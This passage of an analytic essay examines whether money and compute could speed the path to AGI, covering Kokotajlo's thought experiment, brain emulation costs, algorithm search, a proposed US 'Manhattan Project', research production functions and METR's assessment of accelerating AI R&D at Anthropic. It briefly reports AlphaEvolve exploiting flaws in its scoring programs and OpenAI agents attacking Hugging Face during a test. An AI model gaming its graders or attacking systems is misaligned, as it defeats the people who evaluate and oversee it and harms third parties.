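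### Kokotajlo's trillionfold increase

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times as much computing. (OOM stands for order of magnitude.) This is a thousand times the increase that McCarthy had told Moravec might not be enough. A project could spend about 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, compared with 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> for GPT-3. Kokotajlo proposed five:

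- OmegaStar, a neural network as large as a human brain, would learn to play thousands of computer games and to predict text, images and video.
- Amp(GPT-7) would be an enormous language model, with many copies working together like the staff of an organization.
- Crystal Nights would evolve intelligent creatures in a simulated world. Its budget is a millionth of Cotra's estimate, so the researchers would have to breed for intelligence far more efficiently than nature did.
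- Skunkworks would design machines by simulating a candidate, changing it and trying again. NASA engineers had used this method to design an antenna for a spacecraft.
- Neuromorph would start from an incomplete brain scan and search for values of the missing details that make the model behave like a brain.

Kokotajlo thought it very likely that at least one of the five projects would lead to AI that transforms the world. His question makes the disagreement more precise, because people who say that computing power cannot produce human-level AI without new ideas have to explain why all five would fail.

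Describing a project is much easier than making it work, and having five projects helps less than it seems to, because several could fail for the same reason. OmegaStar, Amp(GPT-7) and Crystal Nights all need skills learned in training to carry over to unfamiliar problems, an ability Sutskever thinks current methods lack. Skunkworks needs accurate simulations, which engineers have for antennas but not for most of biology.

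Data could be a problem too. At 20 tokens per parameter, a language model trained with 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP would need about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> tokens. That is about 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of all the public text people have written. Kokotajlo planned to add video and audio, but nobody knows how well they would replace text.

Even if he is right, no crash project could buy his trillionfold increase in compute. On a constant budget, the price would have to halve forty times. Training compute has grown about a thousandfold since GPT-3, and at fivefold growth a year, the remaining billionfold increase would take another twelve or thirteen years. Companies have also kept improving their methods, so we can't tell from their progress what the ideas of 2020 could have achieved on their own.

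### Mapping a brain

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist then at Xerox, studied the other route, brain copying, in *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989). He thought examining brains might be faster than rediscovering the principles of intelligence. Evolution had taken perhaps 100 million years, so even researchers who worked 100,000 times as fast would need a thousand years. He expected advances in microscopes and computers to make a complete map of the human brain's connections possible within "a few decades".

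At the time, biologists had mapped one complete nervous system, that of a nematode worm with about 300 nerve cells. They had traced the cells by hand through images of very thin slices. Programs could follow a cell from one slice to the next, but people had to watch for mistakes. Thirty-seven years later, researchers have complete wiring diagrams for a few more worms and two fruit flies, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*. A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, a mouse's 70 million and a human's 86 billion, so Merkle was probably too optimistic about the date.

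He was right about what would make the work slow. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Checking and correcting the computer's tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, because one mouse neuron can take a person forty hours or more. Even this may be too low, since Schons puts the current price of checking at about $1,000 a neuron, or $70 billion for the whole brain.

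Schons thinks better methods have reduced the total to about $100 million, although later in the same article he puts the first mouse map in the "low hundreds of millions". He gives three reasons. Researchers can now swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so cheaper light microscopes can show its finest connections. A non-profit called E11 Bio marks each neuron with a distinctive combination of coloured proteins, much as Merkle suggested doing with about a dozen stains. A Google program called PATHFINDER cuts human checking by a factor of about 80.

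PATHFINDER's saving would cut the cost of checking in Wellcome's estimate to between $90 million and $260 million. The higher of Schons's two figures is therefore easier to believe, at least until somebody maps a whole mouse brain. Multiplying by 1,000 gives about $100 billion for the first human map.

### From a map to a working copy

A wiring diagram doesn't show how a brain behaves. According to Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap based on an Oxford workshop, engineers copying a brain would also need a database of all the relevant details and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. They would not need to know why a piece of the brain has its structure or how the parts together produce intelligence. This is the clearest case for replacing understanding with brute force, but it depends on knowing which details are relevant.

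Copying every neuron separately would take more computing than Moravec's estimate for the brain allowed, but he pointed out in *Ripples and Puddles* that it would also make the design easier to find by leaving fewer possibilities to consider. A larger computer could therefore make up for some ignorance about how groups of neurons work together, but not for ignorance about the neurons themselves.

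The nematode shows how serious that ignorance is. Scientists published its wiring diagram in 1986, and according to Schons, a computer of that decade could have run simple models of 2,000 neurons. Yet nobody has produced a complete working copy of the worm. To set the numbers in such a model, researchers need to record what each neuron does in a living animal. The best recordings cover about half the worm's neurons for a few minutes, because its head moves too quickly for the software to follow.

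Researchers at Fudan University in China came close to testing the budget claim directly. In 2024 they simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain but with fewer connections, on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of normal speed. They had to guess the connections from a scan of one researcher's brain that was far too coarse to show individual cells, and the simulation did not think. They had enough computing power to run a network of that size but lacked the brain data to put into it, a problem the Human Brain Project had also faced.

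A model of the fruit fly has done better because its builders had the real wiring diagram. When they simulated sugar on its taste neurons, activity spread through the network much as it does in a living fly and triggered feeding. But most of the model was switched off during the test, and it could not learn or fly. Learning may be the hardest part to copy, because it changes the connections over hours or days, and the methods that show every connection work only on dead tissue.

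Schons expects an accurate copy of a fly or young fish brain within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that works, he expects a copy of a mouse brain in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a copy of a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the costs could be ten times higher and that the human copy could take another 20 to 50 years. The human copy would probably combine data from many people, so it would not be a copy of any one person's brain.

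A crash project would help more with brain copying than with simulated evolution, because money can buy microscopes and pay for many laboratories to work in parallel. But nobody has invented a way to record every neuron in a living human brain, so the project could not simply buy one. Schons hopes that researchers will learn to infer a neuron's activity from its structure and chemistry. Learning to do so would be a discovery about how neurons work, even if it revealed nothing about how they produce thought.

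### Searching for algorithms

Computers can also search for new algorithms, a much smaller task than evolving or copying a whole mind. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real and colleagues at Google began with empty programs, randomly changed them using basic mathematical operations, and kept those that best learned to classify small images. After a great many attempts, the search rediscovered simple neural networks and the standard method of training them. That is impressive for a process that started with no machine-learning methods, but researchers had known those ideas for decades, and the team had divided each program in advance into parts for setting up, predicting and learning.

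Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs. It runs each new program, scores the result and keeps the best programs as starting points for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969. It also found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

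These were real discoveries, so computing can produce at least some new ideas. But AlphaEvolve's language models had already learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics and code, whereas AutoML-Zero started from nothing. AlphaEvolve's results got worse when the team used only a smaller model, and also when they removed the evolutionary search, so neither the models' knowledge nor the search was enough by itself.

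Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025). It matched the best known answer to most of them and improved on several. It also exploited flaws in the scoring programs, and did better when an expert gave it a useful hint. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), Yuksekgonul and colleagues also kept training the language model on its own attempts at a single problem. They got record results in mathematics and in writing fast code for graphics processors, for a few hundred dollars a problem.

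All these successes depended on a quick and reliable way to score each attempt. A program can count multiplications in a fraction of a second, but nobody has a comparable test for a new way of training a general intelligence. The obvious test is to train a model and see what it can do. If each trial took 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, a million trials would take 10<sup>26</sup>, about as much as a large training run, which a company could afford. But a search using such small models would tend to miss ideas that help mainly in large ones, as the transformer did.

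## What a dedicated budget could buy now, and whether progress would run away

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It was the first of the 32 recommendations in the commission's annual report. According to the news site MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as systems that match or beat people in every kind of thinking. A forum post, *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, quotes the commission's proposal to give leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts and funding. The commission did not name a sum.

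In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large a training run the United States could complete by the end of 2027 if it spent as heavily as it had on its most famous projects.

1. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP a year and the Apollo programme 0.8%. Those shares now come to about $122 billion and $244 billion. Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at the higher rate.
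2. They allowed a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip provides 2.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP a second per dollar, and they expected this figure to improve by 30% a year. Three years of purchases would then provide about 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP a second.
3. They assumed that the chips would do useful arithmetic at 40% of full speed, and that less precise arithmetic would double that speed. In 100 days the machine would perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP.
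4. They then projected Nvidia's American sales. Pooling all those chips would give one project the equivalent of 27 million H100s. With the same allowances, those could perform about 1.9 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, close to the 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> that Berg and Ho gave as their main estimate.
5. They estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027, and the government could direct much of it to one site.

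The resulting run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 and 400 times as much as Grok 4. Berg and Ho thought this would put the United States about two years ahead of the existing trend.

Pooling all the country's AI chips would by itself provide about one of those two years, because it would give a single organization four or five times as much computing as the largest existing project. The $244 billion is also close to the $230 billion a year that Berg and Ho expected Americans to spend on this hardware anyway, so the project would mostly redirect chips, much as Moravec's scenarios gave a few researchers everyone else's computers.

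The power estimate looks too low. Running 27 million H100s in servers would take about 38 gigawatts, including cooling. Berg and Ho reduced this by assuming newer chips would be more efficient, which is reasonable. They also seem to have multiplied the result by 40%, the share of their full speed that the chips reach when doing useful arithmetic. But a chip waiting for data still draws a good deal of power. Without the 40% adjustment, the project would need about 18 gigawatts, more than twice the new gas generation planned for 2027.

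### What companies already spend

Four companies have since planned to spend far more than the imagined project. Their capital spending plans for 2026 total $725 billion, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, from Tom's Hardware. That is three times the Apollo-sized budget and about 2.4% of American GDP.

However, the companies are rivals, and they spend this money around the world on everything from warehouses to chips for answering customers' questions. No single training run gets more than a small part of it. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. That is an eighth of the power Berg and Ho wanted a single site to have by December 2027.

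Government money would therefore make less difference now than in 2024. If the computing used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, doubling it saves only about five months by the rule from Moravec's model. Pooling could still save more time, but the companies would have to give up chips they use to earn revenue.

The project would also need a great deal of computing for experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, which left nine times as much for other research. A machine that spends 100 days of the year on its final run has 265 left for experiments, or less than three times as much computing as the run uses. To keep OpenAI's proportions, the project would have to cut its final run to about 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

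### When more money stops buying more computing

Steps 2 and 3 of the estimate treat the price of a chip as fixed, however many the project buys. That works for a small buyer, but a large one would push prices up. One company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory attached to them. New factories take years to build, and until they open, a buyer with twice the money mainly outbids other customers.

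Power stations are slow to build too. Berg and Ho cite an earlier Epoch finding that plants larger than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years. They expected government backing to shorten this, since the Defense Production Act lets the US government put its own orders first. Data centres can go up much faster. xAI built the first Colossus in just over four months, when even 16 months would have been impressive. But local opposition can stop data centres from being built. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American projects cancelled for this reason in the first three months of 2026.

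An older Epoch AI report estimated that the 1 to 5 gigawatt campuses companies were discussing for 2030 would support training runs of 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. The crash project would try to reach the upper part of that range three years early, so it would have to speed up construction as well as pay for it.

Researchers also have to do some of the work one step at a time. Before a very large training run, a developer trains a series of smaller models to check that nothing will go wrong, and needs the results of each before designing the next. Berg and Ho suggest this may be partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than OpenAI expected.

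The project might also run out of text, like Kokotajlo's enormous language model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP needs about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> tokens, nearly three times Epoch's estimate of all public text.

### Researchers and experiments

Suppose the project gets its chips. It still has to improve its methods, and research takes both people and computing for experiments. For the kind of production function that Hanson wanted from Moravec, economists often use this formula:

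*F* = [γ*K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1−γ)*L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

- *F* is the effective amount of research.
- *K* is the computing available for experiments.
- *L* is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- γ sets how much weight computing has relative to labour.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

When σ is high, researchers who are short of computing can make up for it by thinking harder about which experiments to run, but when it is low, even the cleverest have to wait for the experiments.

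The next table gives the two inputs equal weight (γ = 0.5). It starts with one unit of each, which produces one unit of research, and then increases only the labour.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1 million times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | 2 |

(At exactly σ = 1 the formula becomes *K*<sup>γ</sup>*L*<sup>1−γ</sup>.) Any σ below 1 limits how much extra labour can raise output, but the limit varies enormously with σ. With the same number of chips, a million AI researchers for every human one would only double output at σ = 0.5, but would multiply it by 88 at σ = 0.9. A shortage of computing could therefore rule out unlimited acceleration and still allow a very large increase in speed.

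Because people and computing have equal weights, the table's results also hold when the two are swapped. At σ = 0.5, a project that buys 100 times the computing for the same number of people gets slightly less than twice the research. Moravec's team of ten with everybody's computers could face this limit.

### One set of data, two elasticities

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ using figures on staff, wages, chip prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade. The more the companies shifted towards computing in response, the easier it must be to replace one with the other.

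They first counted computing in plain FLOP and got σ = 2.58, which means that labour and computing replace each other easily. They then counted it in experiments nearly as large as the best current model, because a small test may not show what works at full size, and got σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

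Suppose, for example, that the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth relative to wages, and a laboratory responds by using 100 times as much computing per researcher. Since 100 is 10<sup>2</sup>, σ measured in FLOPs is 2. Now suppose that the best models have also become 100 times as large. Each researcher can still run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages. The laboratory has not replaced any experiments with labour despite the higher price, so σ measured in full-size experiments is 0.

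Counting large experiments is sensible, but the data can hardly test the idea. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, and from it they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they warned that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. They also had only 27 observations, and their staff numbers included people who did no research.

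The answer matters because σ determines whether AI researchers could cause an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the efficiency of algorithms, *A*, improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = θ*A*<sup>φ</sup>*F*<sup>λ</sup>

Here θ is a constant. If φ is less than 1, each percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. If λ is less than 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, better algorithms also let the same chips run more copies of it, so labour grows with *A*.

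If σ is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ > 1. Earlier research suggests this is possible, though the evidence is mixed. If σ is below 1, experiments eventually limit *F*, and progress explodes only when φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu think that is fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI. Solomonoff's 1985 model left out experiments and, in this notation, assumed that φ and λ were both 1, so it necessarily predicted an explosion.

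Some tasks may also remain beyond the AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets the computing problem aside and examines when AI labour can replace human labour. In its model, better technology makes AI researchers cheaper to run and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect matters because a research project needs all its tasks done. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the project can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly.

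### How strong the feedback has to be

Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes Whitfill and Wu, argue that this does not follow even if AI takes over all AI research. They look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Progress accelerates in this way when

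*r* × *e* × *s* > 1

- *r* is the return to research. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that the effort going into research also triples, so *r* = ln 3/ln 3 = 1.
- *s* is the effect of better algorithms on ability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. From the past relation between compute and scores, they take *s* = 6.5.
- *e* is the extra research effort that results when AI systems gain one point on the index. Nobody has measured this directly.

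The feedback therefore sustains itself if *e* is above 1/6.5, or about 15% a point.

A rough comparison comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Fourfold growth over 16 points is a compound rate of 9% a point, well below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because labour is only one input to research.

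With *e* at 9%, the product is about 0.56. A 10% improvement in algorithms leads to AI systems that add about 5.6%, then 3.2%, 1.8% and so on. The gains shrink each round, as in the less explosive of Chalmers's two examples, and the total comes to about 23%.

The verdict depends on how fast efficiency improves, which researchers disagree about. If it improves tenfold a year, as Anson Ho of Epoch guesses, *r* rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% in the rough comparison. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation helps identify what has to be measured, but it can't yet show whether the industry is above or below the threshold.

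Cunningham and colleagues also explain how an acceleration could begin and then stop. Suppose a model's training has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI researchers make one of them almost free. Total efficiency nearly doubles and then stops improving, because the other part still costs as much as before. Some methods are also close to their limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest.

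AI systems might also get much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, including improving algorithms, but improve slowly at everything else. This could produce major advances in mathematics while leaving most of the economy much as it was. The progress might still spread to other tasks, because a system searching for better algorithms could find one that learns efficiently from experience, which Sutton and Sutskever think is missing.

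Growth could also sustain itself through revenue. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which produce more capable AI. This loop does not require AI to do any research, but it is slower because chips and power stations take time to build.

### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence about AI's part in AI research comes from the companies that sell AI. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, and Claude rated how far AI had automated each kind of task. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude did none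 of the work fully autonomously. The share it led had been under 1% in February.

The rise is striking, but the company's own model produced the ratings, and the index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. Anthropic has also said that its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher there could achieve. He assumed a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

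According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI aims to have a model by March 2028 that can advance AI research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A target set by a company that needs investors is weak evidence about when such a model will exist.

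### A doubling at Anthropic

Better evidence arrived in November. METR had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and the test scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

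The evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. They guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of it, mostly by helping human researchers. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that METR did not think AI alone could yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

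Doubling the pace of overall progress implies a much larger change in methods. Suppose again that training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means effective compute grows by a factor of 15<sup>2</sup>, or 225, each year. If training compute still grows 5-fold, efficiency has to grow 45-fold. These are industry-wide estimates and may not fit Anthropic, but 45 is high enough to suggest that the test scores overstate the improvement. METR raised the same possibility because its index covers tasks that are easy to check.

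The result also depends on which developers' models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main index gave an acceleration of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models but 1.4 times when METR included every developer's. Outsiders cannot check the work because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

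The next table separates what the companies and their staff reported about themselves from what an outside group estimated.

| Figure | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of research work | Anthropic, about itself | Ratings by Claude |
| 8 times as much merged code | Anthropic, about itself | Company records |
| Staff 4 times as productive | Anthropic's staff, about themselves | Survey |
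| Staff 12 times as productive, October 2026 | Anthropic's staff, about themselves | Informal polls, which METR called very weak evidence |
| 100-fold rise in the share of research computing used by coding systems | OpenAI, about itself | Company announcement |
| Progress about twice as fast | METR | Anthropic's data, mostly unpublished |

The twelvefold figure was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If we took both figures literally, the feedback would pass the 15% threshold unless the newer model scored more than 4.5 points above Mythos 5. The polls are too unreliable to support that conclusion, which is a reason to measure productivity properly.

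Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In its August risk report, the company did not consider the threshold crossed, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed it. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based the statement to investors on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

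In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes the METR report as a sign that AI might be less than a year from improving itself without people, though he calls this a naive extrapolation. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, which supports him, but it had little confidence in that finding and had changed its mind several times. The pace could also have doubled even if the feedback were too weak to sustain itself, because Anthropic's staff and computing kept growing throughout.

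### Pauses that money could not prevent

Developers also slowed down in 2026 for reasons unrelated to their budgets. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The month before, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

Anthropic raised money in a record stock-market debut in November. The same month, Amodei announced that the company was postponing the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January to work on security and safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

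Chalmers's machines could pass through infinitely many doublings in four years because each doubling took half as long as the one before. Adding a fixed wait of even 14 days to every round would rule this out, since infinitely many rounds would then take infinitely long. But Anthropic could still fit as many as 26 rounds into a year, compared with four to six under the longer wait, and its rivals would not have to wait at all.
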